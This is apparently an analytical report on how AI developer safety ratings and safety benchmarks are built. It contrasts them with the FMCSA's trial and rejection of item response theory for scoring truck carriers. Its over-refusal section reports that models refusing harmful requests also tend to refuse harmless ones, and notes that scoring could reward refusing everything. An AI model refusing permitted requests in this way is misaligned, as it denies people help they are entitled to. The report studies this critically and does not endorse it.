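A process can also exist mainly on paper. The Index's reviewers found that several companies treated whistleblowers in ways inconsistent with their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. On safety frameworks, the reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers and that nobody at xAI has clear authority to act when a model crosses a danger threshold. The reviewers could see these weaknesses and mark the companies down for them, but a process that looks sound and doesn't work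 would still earn a good grade.

Disclosures may also leave out whole categories of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies had told investors. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This isn't surprising, since US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. The AI Safety Index asks for much more, but it also depends largely on what companies decide to write down.

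A developer can get low grades for its safety processes and still have a model that scores well on safety tests. Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework and got an F for Risk Assessment, but its model had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight that the reviewers saw. Perhaps the company trains its models carefully and documents little, or perhaps the benchmark is too easy.

Researchers could test some processes without waiting for a catastrophe. For example, they could check whether models that outsiders examined before release are harder to jailbreak afterwards, or whether companies with better whistleblowing policies receive fewer complaints of retaliation. Positive results wouldn't show that a company could control a superhuman system, but negative results would be a good reason to drop an indicator.

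### When the indices agree

Another way to check a rating is to compare it with other ratings. The table shows the AI Safety Index beside SaferAI's 2025 scores for safety frameworks and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. It includes every company that appears in the AI Safety Index and at least one of the others.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
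|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 |

SaferAI ranks its five companies in the same order as the Index, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, and two random orders of five companies would agree at least this well only about 4% of the time.

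The AI Safety Index and the transparency index have a correlation of 0.79 across eight companies. The same three companies come top in both, but the correlation among the other five is only 0.2. Among those five, DeepSeek ranks first for transparency but fourth in the AI Safety Index.

The Index agrees with SaferAI partly because its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The Index also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its Existential Safety domain and other groups' benchmarks in its Current Harms domain. An error in any of these sources could therefore appear in two scorecards, and readers could mistake the matching results for independent confirmation.

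This borrowing probably isn't the main reason for the agreement. Averaging the other five letter grades, without the Safety Frameworks domain, leaves the five companies that SaferAI rated in the same order. But reviewers who had read SaferAI's evidence might still have carried their impressions into other domains.

A more basic overlap is that all three ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. The transparency index measures only disclosure, so a measure of safety should agree less with it than with other measures of safety. The correlation of 0.79 could mean that careful companies also tend to be open, or that the AI Safety Index partly measures openness. Removing the AI Safety Index's Information Sharing domain doesn't help settle which, because the eight companies stay in the same order. A more demanding comparison would use a rating based only on evidence that companies don't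 control, such as attack tests and court records.

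## Item response theory as a repair for truck-safety scores

Joe DeLorenzo, FMCSA's head of enforcement, summed up the National Academies' verdict by saying that the SMS was pretty good but lacked a principled scientific approach, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The panel objected mainly to the details of the calculation, some of which it called "ad hoc and not fully supported by empirical studies" (quoted in Lockridge, 2018, *CSA Gets Ready for Another Take*).

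The panel recommended that FMCSA build a replacement over two years using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models developed for scoring tests, and adopt it if it identified unsafe carriers well. FMCSA built and tested an IRT model, then rejected it in 2023. Some of FMCSA's reasons apply to any IRT model, but the most damaging ones probably apply only to the model it built.

### How IRT marks a school test

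Suppose two pupils each answer 20 of 30 mathematics questions correctly. They get the same ordinary mark, but an IRT model also takes account of which questions they got right. It assumes each pupil has an ability, θ (theta), which nobody can observe directly. It describes each question by its *difficulty*, the ability at which a pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its *discrimination*, how sharply that chance rises with ability.

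Sedransk (2018), in *About item response theory models and how they work*, uses a deliberately useless question to explain discrimination to a trucking audience. The question asks whether a driver was born on a day of the month that contains a 5. Fewer than 10% of drivers would say yes, so the question is difficult in a sense. But the answer has nothing to do with safe driving, so the question's discrimination is zero and the model gives it no weight.

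A common version of the model is:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(β + αθ)))

Here α is the question's discrimination, and β reflects how easy the question is for an average pupil, whose θ is 0. If α is 2 and β is 0, a weak pupil (θ = −1) has a 12% chance of answering correctly and a strong one (θ = 1) has an 88% chance. If α is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of the pupil's ability. Some papers, such as *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), replace β + αθ with the equivalent α(θ − *b*), where *b* = −β ÷ α is the question's difficulty.

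Sedransk describes a slow but simple way to estimate the pupils' abilities and the questions' properties at the same time, even though each depends on the other. The analyst starts with rough scores for the pupils, uses them to estimate each question's curve, uses the curves to rescore the pupils, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. The model can also score a pupil who never saw some of the questions, provided that the gaps aren't a sign of ability.

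### Treating violations as questions

A roadside inspection resembles a test in which every rule is a yes-or-no question. The National Academies panel counted 899 possible violations and six types of inspection, each covering a different subset of the rules. The panel thought the SMS was already close to an IRT model because it groups violations into categories and weights some more heavily. The main difference is that FMCSA sets the weights using expert opinion and old data, whereas an IRT model keeps re-estimating them.

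The core of the panel's model has three lines:

violations found ~ Binomial(number of inspections, *p*)

logit(*p*) = β + αθ

θ ~ Normal(0, 1)

In the first line, each inspection has the same chance, *p*, of turning up a particular violation at a given carrier. The second line is the school-test formula rewritten using logit(*p*), which means ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). β now represents how common the violation is at an average carrier, and α represents how well the violation separates safe carriers from unsafe ones. The third line assumes that carriers' values of θ follow a bell curve.

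The model treats a violation like a right answer on a test, so a higher θ means a less safe carrier. In the panel's main chapter on the model, a higher θ means a safer carrier, but the chapter's numerical examples use the scale described here.

In *Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data*, an appendix to the panel's report, Spertus (2017) estimated α and β for a set of driving violations. For following too closely, β is −5.5 and α is 0.871. The chance of this violation in one inspection of an average carrier is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + e^5.5), or 0.41%. A carrier with a θ of 2 is worse than about 98% of carriers. Its β + αθ is −5.5 + 0.871 × 2 = −3.758, so its chance of the violation is 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.758), or 2.3%.

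The same calculation gives the last two columns of this table for other violations.

| Violation | β | α | Times recorded | Chance per inspection, average carrier | Chance per inspection, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, 6–10 mph over the limit | −3.6 | 0.760 | 18,946 | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Speeding, 11–14 mph over | −4.7 | 0.620 | 6,629 | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Speeding, 15 mph or more over | −5.3 | 0.459 | 3,549 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
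| Breaking lane restrictions | −4.5 | 0.839 | 8,328 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Not wearing a seat belt | −4.7 | 0.627 | 6,532 | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Following too closely | −5.5 | 0.871 | 3,010 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

To score a carrier, the model works backwards from its violations to its θ. With a little calculus, the three lines above give the most plausible value:

θ = sum of α × (violations found − violations expected at that θ)

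Suppose that 100 inspections of a carrier's drivers have found two cases of following too closely, and consider only that violation. A rate of 2% corresponds to a θ of 1.85. But the formula gives 0.94, because a carrier with a θ of 0.94 would be expected to have 0.92 such violations, and 0.871 × (2 − 0.92) = 0.94. Lowering the estimate in this way is a form of shrinkage. Under the bell curve, carriers as bad as 1.85 are rare, so some of the bad record is probably due to luck.

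In the formula, α acts as a severity weight because each violation raises the score roughly in proportion to its α. A clean inspection lowers the score slightly because it raises the expected number of violations.

### What the weights mean

The model estimates α from which violations tend to occur at the same carriers, without using crash data. A high α therefore means that a violation is typical of companies that also break other rules, not that it is especially dangerous.

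In a 2018 presentation on the National Academies study, FMCSA pointed out that IRT reversed the experts' order for speeding offences. Experts ranked driving 15 miles per hour or more over the limit first and driving 6 to 10 over last, but the milder offence has the higher α. This would make no sense if α measured danger. One possible explanation is that many drivers at a lax company go slightly too fast, while extreme speeding more often reflects one reckless driver. The milder offence would then be better evidence about the company, even though extreme speeding is more likely to kill someone.

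A regulator that cares about both would need to account for danger separately in the model. The panel suggested Bayesian estimation, in which FMCSA could start with its existing severity weights as prior beliefs and gradually revise them as data accumulated. It could also fix some weights, such as those for hazardous-materials violations, if it considered them important regardless of the data.

### Inspections, categories and time

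The panel proposed a second equation for how often a carrier gets inspected:

number of inspections ~ Poisson(miles driven × inspection rate)

The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The rate in this equation can depend on factors unrelated to safety, such as where a company drives and what it carries. In Spertus's data, the rate was about 1.8 inspections per 100,000 miles, so a carrier that drove a million miles would expect about 18 inspections.

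If that carrier had 36 inspections instead, the reason might be that it drives past a busy inspection station every day, or that police keep stopping its drivers for speeding. The panel suggested linking a carrier's unexplained excess of inspections to its θ and estimating the strength of that link from the data. The excess then raises θ if unsafe carriers attract more inspections, and has no effect if excess inspections are unrelated to safety. The SMS doesn't use this information in categories such as Vehicle Maintenance, where the number of inspections is only a denominator.

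One θ may not be enough, since a company can have careful mechanics and reckless drivers. In a *multidimensional* model, each carrier has a separate θ for each category of violation. The categories can be correlated, so that a bad maintenance record slightly raises the estimate for unsafe driving as well. The panel also described a *bifactor* model, which keeps one overall score and adds a second trait for each category:

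logit(*p*) = β + αθ + γφ

θ is still the carrier's general safety, and φ is its particular tendency towards violations in one category, after allowing for θ. The company with careful mechanics and reckless drivers might have an average θ, a high φ for driving and a low φ for maintenance. FMCSA could use θ to decide whom to contact and φ to decide what to investigate. The estimates would also test whether an overall score makes sense. If the γs were large and the αs close to zero, the categories would have little in common and θ would mean very little.

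Finally, the panel would replace the SMS's time weights of 3, 2 and 1 with a smooth curve that falls almost to zero after 24 months. A carrier's score would no longer jump when a violation turned six months old.

### Ranking by the chance of being unsafe

An IRT model estimated in this way gives each carrier a best estimate of θ and a range of plausible values. It can therefore score any carrier with at least one inspection, and the range is wide when there has been only one. The SMS gives an exact percentile to carriers that meet its data-sufficiency standard and does not give the others a percentile.

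The National Academies panel also wanted FMCSA to use this uncertainty in the ranking. The agency would sort carriers by the probability that their true θ is among the worst, instead of by their estimated θ. The panel illustrated this with five hypothetical carriers.

| Carrier | Estimated θ | Rank by estimate | Probability of being among the worst | Rank by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
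| 2 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

Carrier 2's estimated safety is worse than Carrier 3's, but much less certain. An agency with time for two investigations would choose Carriers 1 and 3.

The panel described the probabilities as each carrier's chance of being one of the two worst of the five. That can't be right, because the probabilities would then have to add up to 2, and they add up to 2.88. They make sense as each carrier's chance of exceeding a fixed cutoff, which is how the panel drew them in an accompanying graph.

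The example is also rather extreme. If the cutoff were 0.4 and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the standard error would be about 1.0 for Carrier 2 and 0.03 for Carrier 3. The standard deviation of θ across all carriers is also 1, so FMCSA would have learned almost nothing from Carrier 2's inspections. Carrier 3 would need an enormous number of inspections for an error that small. With more ordinary differences in data, the two rankings would disagree less often.

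The rule suits an agency that wants to avoid wasted visits, but it favours small carriers, because their estimates are so uncertain that they rarely show a high probability of being among the worst. The panel acknowledged that it would be "very difficult" to classify small carriers as unsafe unless FMCSA ranked them separately. Separate groups would bring back some of the arbitrary boundaries that IRT was supposed to remove, since a company could move into a different group by buying one truck.

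Both rankings are relative, so the panel also proposed an absolute version. FMCSA would use θ to estimate each carrier's crash rate per mile in the following year and choose a rate it considered unacceptable. It might then flag only carriers with at least an 80% probability of exceeding that rate. If the whole industry became safer, FMCSA would flag fewer companies. This step is the first to use crash data, and it would show whether θ was related to crashes.

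### A demonstration with 865 carriers

Spertus tried a simple version of the model on data from 2014 and 2015. He included only the 865 carriers with at least 100 vehicles that each averaged between 80,000 and 200,000 miles a year. He used only the 35 Unsafe Driving violations that appeared at five or more carriers.

The resulting θ was almost the same as a much simpler number, the carrier's violations per inspection. Spertus's table of the 20 violations with the highest α suggests why. The four most common made up 72% of the recorded cases in the table, and their αs ranged only from 0.62 to 0.84, so a weighted count came out much like a plain one. Large fleets also have enough inspections that shrinkage makes little difference.

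The rank correlation between θ and crashes per mile was only 0.23, partly because of chance. At the national crash rate, a fleet of 100 trucks would have about five crashes in two years, and luck could easily make that three or seven. Spertus didn't say that the crashes came after the data used to estimate θ, so the correlation isn't a test of whether θ predicts crashes. He also didn't calculate the same correlation for the SMS. A plain violation rate would presumably have correlated with crashes about as strongly as θ did, since the two were nearly identical.

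Some of the weights are also unreliable. The highest α, 0.931, belongs to a general code for speeding that inspectors had recorded only ten times. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Spertus used a standard prior that allows only positive values and has a median of 2.7, which probably pulled the αs of rare violations upwards. The prior also ruled out the possibility that a violation is more common at carriers with otherwise good records.

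Spertus called the model "in many ways a toy model" and presented it as a proof of concept. It shows that software can fit IRT to trucking data, but not whether the method works for small carriers, where the SMS most needed repair. For driving violations, he also thought miles driven might be a better measure of exposure than inspections, because speeding often causes an inspection.

### FMCSA's trial

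FMCSA responded to the recommendation by hiring specialists in large IRT models and paying the National Academies to run a standing expert committee to advise it. Panel co-chair Sharon-Lise Normand had defended the two-year timetable in Transport Topics' *Complex Proposed CSA Replacement May Take Time to Decipher* as a way to avoid "falling off a cliff". In early 2018, FMCSA expected to finish its evaluation by autumn 2019, but it didn't publish its decision until February 2023.

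The FMCSA notice gave five reasons for rejecting IRT:

- The model was "heavily biased" towards flagging small carriers that had few inspections with violations and spent little time on the road.
- It didn't adjust for mileage or number of vehicles in Unsafe Driving. The carriers it flagged there had much lower crash rates than those flagged by the SMS.
- Most people in the industry would struggle to understand it, whereas they can reproduce SMS results with simple arithmetic.
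- A carrier couldn't calculate its own result or see how a particular violation had affected it, because FMCSA could run the model only for all carriers at once.
- The model took four weeks to run, compared with two days for the SMS.

When FMCSA also tried the model with the SMS's safety event groups and data-sufficiency standards, the results were similar to those of the SMS, so the agency concluded that IRT would reduce transparency without improving safety. It put a full modelling report in the public docket, but the notice itself doesn't give the number of carriers that the IRT model flagged or their crash rate, so readers can't easily judge how large the differences were.

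The work wasn't wasted, because it gave FMCSA several ideas for the revised SMS, including merging similar violations.

Only seven commenters addressed the decision, according to the later FMCSA notice, and five of them supported it, including the American Trucking Associations and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The CVSA, an alliance of enforcement officials, also agreed, but it relied on FMCSA's conclusions, so its support isn't independent evidence against IRT.

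### Why the model flagged small carriers

FMCSA's first finding is puzzling because the panel had predicted the opposite. Shrinkage pulls small carriers' scores towards the average, and ranking by probability makes those carriers even harder to flag. Spertus's estimates suggest how both the finding and the prediction could be right.

A small company might have only two inspections, both of which happened because police caught its driver going 6 to 10 miles per hour over the limit. At an average carrier, only 2.7% of inspections find that violation, so the formula gives the company a θ of 1.41, even after shrinkage. A large company with ten such violations in 100 inspections gets 1.52. Both would rank in roughly the worst tenth of carriers, although the evidence against the small one consists of two traffic stops.

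Two changes would have reduced this problem, and people involved in the panel's report had suggested both.

The first is to use miles as exposure for driving violations, as Spertus proposed. Suppose the small company drove a million miles in the two years. An average carrier would have about half a speeding violation of this kind over that distance, so the company's θ would fall from 1.41 to about 0.8. If the company drove much less, it would still look unsafe, which may be accurate.

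The second is to rank carriers by their probability of being among the worst. Suppose FMCSA wants to find the worst 20% of carriers. On the original inspection-based scores, the small company has about a 70% chance of belonging to that group and the large one has a chance of over 90%, even though their estimates of θ are close. A rule that required 80% certainty would flag only the large company.

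FMCSA didn't explain in the notice how it turned the model's estimates into a ranking. If it sorted carriers by their estimated θ, it left out the part of the panel's proposal designed for carriers with little data. The lack of an exposure adjustment, at least, came from FMCSA's model and not from IRT. The SMS uses vehicles and mileage to adjust Unsafe Driving scores, so the agency had the data for a similar adjustment, although carriers often report mileage badly.

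This also makes the comparison of crash rates less informative. A model without an exposure adjustment did worse than a system that had one. That result is a good reason not to adopt that model, but it is little evidence of how a better one would have performed.

### Similar results under the same rules

IRT and the SMS gave similar results under the same data rules, which is stronger evidence for FMCSA's decision. This fits Spertus's result that θ was almost a plain violation rate, and FMCSA's own finding that customised severity weights mattered less than whether a violation occurred. If the ranking hardly depends on the weights, a better way of estimating them can't improve it much. For an agency that mainly wants a list of companies to contact, two days of computing is preferable to four weeks.

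However, applying the SMS's rules undid several of the improvements IRT was supposed to bring. The data-sufficiency standards left out carriers the panel wanted to score with wide error ranges. The safety event groups brought back sharp boundaries. In categories such as Unsafe Driving, they also sort carriers by their number of inspections with violations, although the panel had advised against grouping carriers by the outcome being measured.

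Comparing which carriers two systems flag also can't show the value of knowing how uncertain each score is. Both systems might flag the same 1,000 companies, but only one might show that the evidence against 300 of them is thin. FMCSA could then send those 300 a letter and investigate the other 700.

### Understanding the score

IRT is harder to explain than the SMS. Transport Topics' *Some Carriers Worry How Proposed Safety Scoring Could Affect Them* reported that regulators struggled to describe IRT in plain language at a public meeting. A trucker can see why texting counts for 10 points if experts consider it very dangerous, but has a harder time accepting that driving 8 miles per hour over the limit counts for more than driving 20 over because of a pattern in other companies' records.

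The complaint that carriers couldn't calculate their own scores is weaker. The National Academies panel pointed out that they can't easily calculate their SMS percentiles either, because these depend on the records of every other carrier in the group. But they can calculate the measure behind the percentile by hand.

FMCSA could have allowed something similar with IRT by publishing α and β for each violation and keeping them fixed for a year. A carrier could then have entered its inspections and violations in a spreadsheet, calculated its θ with the formula above, and seen how one more violation would change it. The full model would have needed a longer formula, but the principle is the same. FMCSA already plans something like this in the revised SMS, where it will update the percentile benchmarks only periodically.

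Fixed weights would also have solved most of the computing-time problem, because scoring carriers is quick once the weights are known. The slow part is estimating the weights from what the panel expected to be 20 to 30 million observations. The panel wanted FMCSA to re-estimate everything monthly, which would have been almost impossible with a four-week run, so the problem came partly from its own proposal. FMCSA also noted that a slow model is harder to test and correct. Annual estimation wouldn't fully remove that disadvantage.

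### Faults that better software wouldn't fix

An IRT model is fitted to the violations that inspectors record, and Sedransk warned that "any systematic bias will become part of the model". Suppose some inspectors write down three codes for one faulty brake and others write down one. The three codes will often occur together, so the model may give each one heavy weight as evidence of a badly run company, even though they partly measure the inspector's habits. The standard model assumes that, among carriers with the same θ, one violation doesn't make another more likely. The panel acknowledged that FMCSA might have to relax this assumption. Merging similar codes, as FMCSA now plans to do, would also help.

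Sedransk considered differences between carriers the biggest challenge. IRT assumes that a violation means the same thing for every carrier, but a company that hauls hazardous loads through northern winters faces different conditions from one that takes vegetables to a local market in the South. She suggested using separate models for large groups of fairly similar carriers, or adjusting for where carriers drive. She raised this concern before FMCSA had finished its model and without access to the work.

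FMCSA tested an adjustment for differences between states while designing the model, and again for the revised SMS. It found that the adjustment didn't help to identify high-risk carriers, and thought it would undermine a grant programme that encourages states to tailor enforcement to local problems. The American Trucking Associations and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) were disappointed, as they were concerned about fairness to companies in strict states. A test of average crash rates can't settle whether the scores are fair, because an adjustment could correct many individual scores without changing the flagged group's crash rate.

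The panel called the trait θ "safety", but a model built only from violations measures whatever those violations have in common, which might be safety, poor paperwork or frequent contact with the police. OOIDA's *What is IRT* (2021) similarly asked for measures with a credible relationship to a carrier's safety. The panel wanted FMCSA to check whether the model fits the data and to use evidence from outside the model to check whether carriers with many violations really operate unsafely, and whether carriers that operate unsafely crash more often.

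For the second, FMCSA could use its investigations, which look for serious and systematic problems inside a company. It used the rate at which investigations found such problems to assess the revised SMS, but its notice doesn't report that rate for carriers the IRT model flagged. The rate would have been particularly useful because investigation findings depend less on luck than crashes do.

While FMCSA was still deciding whether to adopt IRT, Eric Waldinger of SambaSafety, which sells software for managing driver risk, said the company's own IRT models had proved superior to the existing scores (Transport Topics, *Delays Continue for Potential New FMCSA System to Score Carrier Safety*). SambaSafety had a commercial interest in the answer, so his claim is much weaker evidence than a published test.

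The Truck Safety Coalition, the only commenter that clearly opposed the rejection, suggested running IRT alongside the SMS as an additional oversight tool. FMCSA pointed back to the reasons it had already given, but most of them matter less for a second system that doesn't decide who gets an alert. Four weeks of computing once a year would be tolerable, and nobody would need to reproduce the results themselves. If exposure were corrected, the model could supply the error ranges that SMS percentiles still lack.

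## What item response theory can and cannot do for AI safety scores

Item response theory suits AI models better than it suits small trucking companies, because a tester can give every prompt to every model. The model replaces the pupil, the prompt replaces the question, and a safe response counts as a right answer. A higher θ now means a safer model, and a difficult prompt is one that even fairly safe models answer unsafely.

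The method also works when some results are missing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treated each of 38 benchmarks as one question and fitted a single capability scale to 179 models. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but by estimating each benchmark's difficulty they could compare models that had taken different tests. A similar scale would help with the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, where Qwen has no result on one test.

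### Shorter tests

Researchers have mostly used IRT to make testing cheaper. The idea goes back to tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method that estimates a model's full score from a small set of questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) made the test adaptive, so that each new question depends on the model's earlier answers. The next question is the one with the most information about the model:

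information = α² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Here α is the prompt's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing it. If α is 2, a prompt that the model has a 50% chance of passing provides 1 unit of information. A prompt that it has a 99% chance of passing provides only 0.04, so one well-chosen prompt provides as much information as about 25 easy ones.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* applied this method to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 ranked ten new models almost as the full benchmark did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. The advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. On HarmBench, 17 random prompts did as well as 17 chosen ones, and on SafetyBench, random selection needed fewer prompts to reach a correlation of 0.90.

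Shorter tests could let a small organisation test models far more often, but they reproduce the full benchmark's ranking, including any mistakes in it. Six prompts also can't cover AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so they may miss a model that is safe on average but unsafe on one subject.

IRT hardly changed the rankings. The rank correlation between θ and the plain share of safe responses was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Spertus found much the same with trucking violations. The study presents one improvement, which is that θ separates models whose ordinary scores are close to the maximum. On the Anthropic Red Team test, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their θs ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

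That spread is less precise than it looks. When a model passes 99.9% of prompts, each prompt carries about 0.4% of the information it would carry if the model passed half of them. A thousand such prompts therefore provide about as much information as four that the model has an even chance of passing. The order of the safest models can then depend on one or two answers, and on whether the judge marked them correctly. Using harder prompts would improve the ranking more than using a better scoring formula.

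### One trait or several

The two-parameter model ranks AI models in the same order on every prompt, so the one with the higher θ is always more likely to respond safely. This can't be true of two AI models that each do better on a different kind of danger.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from a reasoning benchmark to show that models with similar total scores can answer very differently. Two Mistral models were four right answers apart on a set of 250 questions, but one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Another pair's totals differed by 14 questions, and removing such preferences from the scores moved the two models' ranks by hundreds of places in opposite directions. BBQ is also multiple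 choice and could have the same weakness.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of safety prompts, put 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks to 192 models. It estimated a separate θ for each benchmark and used factor analysis to see which θs rose and fell together. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers prefer three factors but consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed.

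| Factor, as the researchers named it | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity program and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Judging by the last column, some of this structure may come from how the answers were scored. Language models judged every benchmark in the first group and none in the other two, and both benchmarks in the third group were scored by searching for set phrases. Desai and colleagues had already found that two benchmarks agree more when language models judge both. Scoring doesn't explain the truthfulness group as well, because its two benchmarks use different methods. One of them, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it would seem to belong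 with HarmBench, but it was grouped with a test of common misconceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their names for the factors are only summaries. Scoring all the answers with one judge would be a good way to check the grouping.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models on 315 harmful requests in ten languages and found one dominant factor, about seven times as large as the next. On a second dataset it was only three times as large, which they call borderline. These findings are compatible with those of the previous study, though they look opposite, because Zhang and colleagues used only requests that a model should refuse. A model that refuses one kind of harmful request tends to refuse others, but it isn't necessarily truthful, or helpful with harmless requests.

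### Over-refusal

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and models score points for answering them. Models' scores on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. An IRT model fitted only to harmful requests, such as those in AIR-Bench, would give the highest θ to a model that refused everything.

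Adding harmless requests to the average helps, but it makes the average harder to interpret. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged all eight benchmarks, 25 random prompts recovered the ranking with a correlation of only 0.65, because the refusal tests partly cancelled each other out. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.82, but the composite then rewarded models for wrongly refusing harmless requests. Researchers can use statistics to find the trade-off between unnecessary refusals and harmful answers, but somebody still has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

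Reporting the two results separately would be more useful to most buyers. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, for example, came first on AIR-Bench but did badly on XSTest, which includes harmless requests. A hospital and the developer of a children's app might reasonably disagree about whether that combination is good.

### Related models and altered prompts

IRT treats test-takers as separate individuals, but many AI models are closely related. Alibaba made 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The 61 test-takers in the study by Zhang and colleagues were 16 models run with different settings.

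Related models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

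Some of this agreement is not a problem for IRT, because the method already accounts for all models doing badly on hard questions. The problem is the agreement that remains after allowing for difficulty. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that process images and text, and found that the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The difference of 0.14 is a rough estimate of the extra similarity between models in the same family. If analysts ignore this similarity, their error ranges will be too narrow, and the weights will partly reflect whatever distinguishes the largest family from the other models.

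A published prompt can also stop measuring safety once a developer has trained a model on it, because a refusal may then show only that the model has memorised the prompt. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests for memorisation by comparing results on original questions with results on paraphrases. It finds that contamination raises scores but rarely changes the order of models, which is reassuring for rankings. This may hold less well for safety, though, because a developer could train a model to refuse a few hundred known prompts at little cost.

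Keeping some prompts secret is another safeguard. *GIM* (2026), a test of reasoning, has 615 public questions and 205 private ones. *GIM* fixed the difficulty of every question, then estimated each model's ability separately on the two sets. No model did systematically better on the public set. Safety benchmarks could use the same check.

Translation can also change a prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder or easier each prompt became when translated, after accounting for the model and the language's overall effect. Some of the largest differences came from serious mistranslations, which would have counted as safety failures in an ordinary average. Identifying prompts for researchers to inspect is one of the better uses of IRT.

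IRT can't correct for a judge's errors unless the analyst includes the judge in the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers the judge marked as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. An ordinary IRT model would treat any of these sets of marks as correct.

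### Nine companies are too few

Item response theory is much harder to apply to developers. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators, but nobody scores them separately, so an analyst has no data to fit. If the Future of Life Institute marked each of the nine companies as passing or failing each indicator, there would be 9 × 37 = 333 marks. A two-parameter model would have to estimate two numbers for each indicator and one for each company, or 74 + 9 = 83 in total, so there would be about four marks for each number.

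Even Spertus's trucking demonstration, with 865 carriers and 35 violations, had 32 results per parameter, and each result summarised many inspections. The developer ratings that do publish their indicator scores would not give many more scores per parameter than the Index. SaferAI's 12 companies and 65 criteria would give about five, and the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, with 13 companies and 100 indicators, would give six.

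The shortage of data most affects the estimates of the weights. Suppose an indicator's true α is 1 and the analyst knows every company's θ exactly. With nine companies, the estimate of α would still have a standard error of about 0.85, so it could plausibly make the indicator look worthless or more than twice as informative as it is. With 169 models, the standard error would be 0.2.

Sometimes α would have no sensible estimate. If the six companies with the highest θs have a bug bounty and the other three don't, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of α is infinite. Analysts prevent this with *priors*, which are assumptions that pull estimates towards plausible values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed priors even with their large group of models. They split the models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench prompts with the highest α in one half. In the other half,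 these prompts kept only 38% of their discrimination without priors and 76% with them.

With nine companies, strong priors would make the results stable, but the results would mostly reflect those priors. If experts supplied the priors, the result would be close to an expert-weighted score, which the institute could calculate in a spreadsheet. A simpler model that gives every indicator the same discrimination (α) avoids the problem, but it ranks companies exactly as a count of passed indicators would.

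Another objection to IRT would apply even if the Index covered a thousand companies. The National Academies panel could use IRT because the panel assumed that a carrier's safety culture causes its violations. Many of the Index's indicators, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, are instead supposed to make a company safer, as smoke alarms and fire extinguishers make a house safer. If people who own extinguishers often have no alarm, IRT would give extinguishers little weight, even though they still put out fires.

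### Modelling the reviewers

The Index's individual grades are a more promising use for these methods. Exam boards have a similar problem when different examiners mark different essays, and one solution is the *many-facet Rasch model*. It treats the examiner's severity as another number to estimate. For the Index, it could look like this:

ln(chance of a grade ÷ chance of the next grade down) = company's standard − domain's difficulty − reviewer's severity − difficulty of that grade

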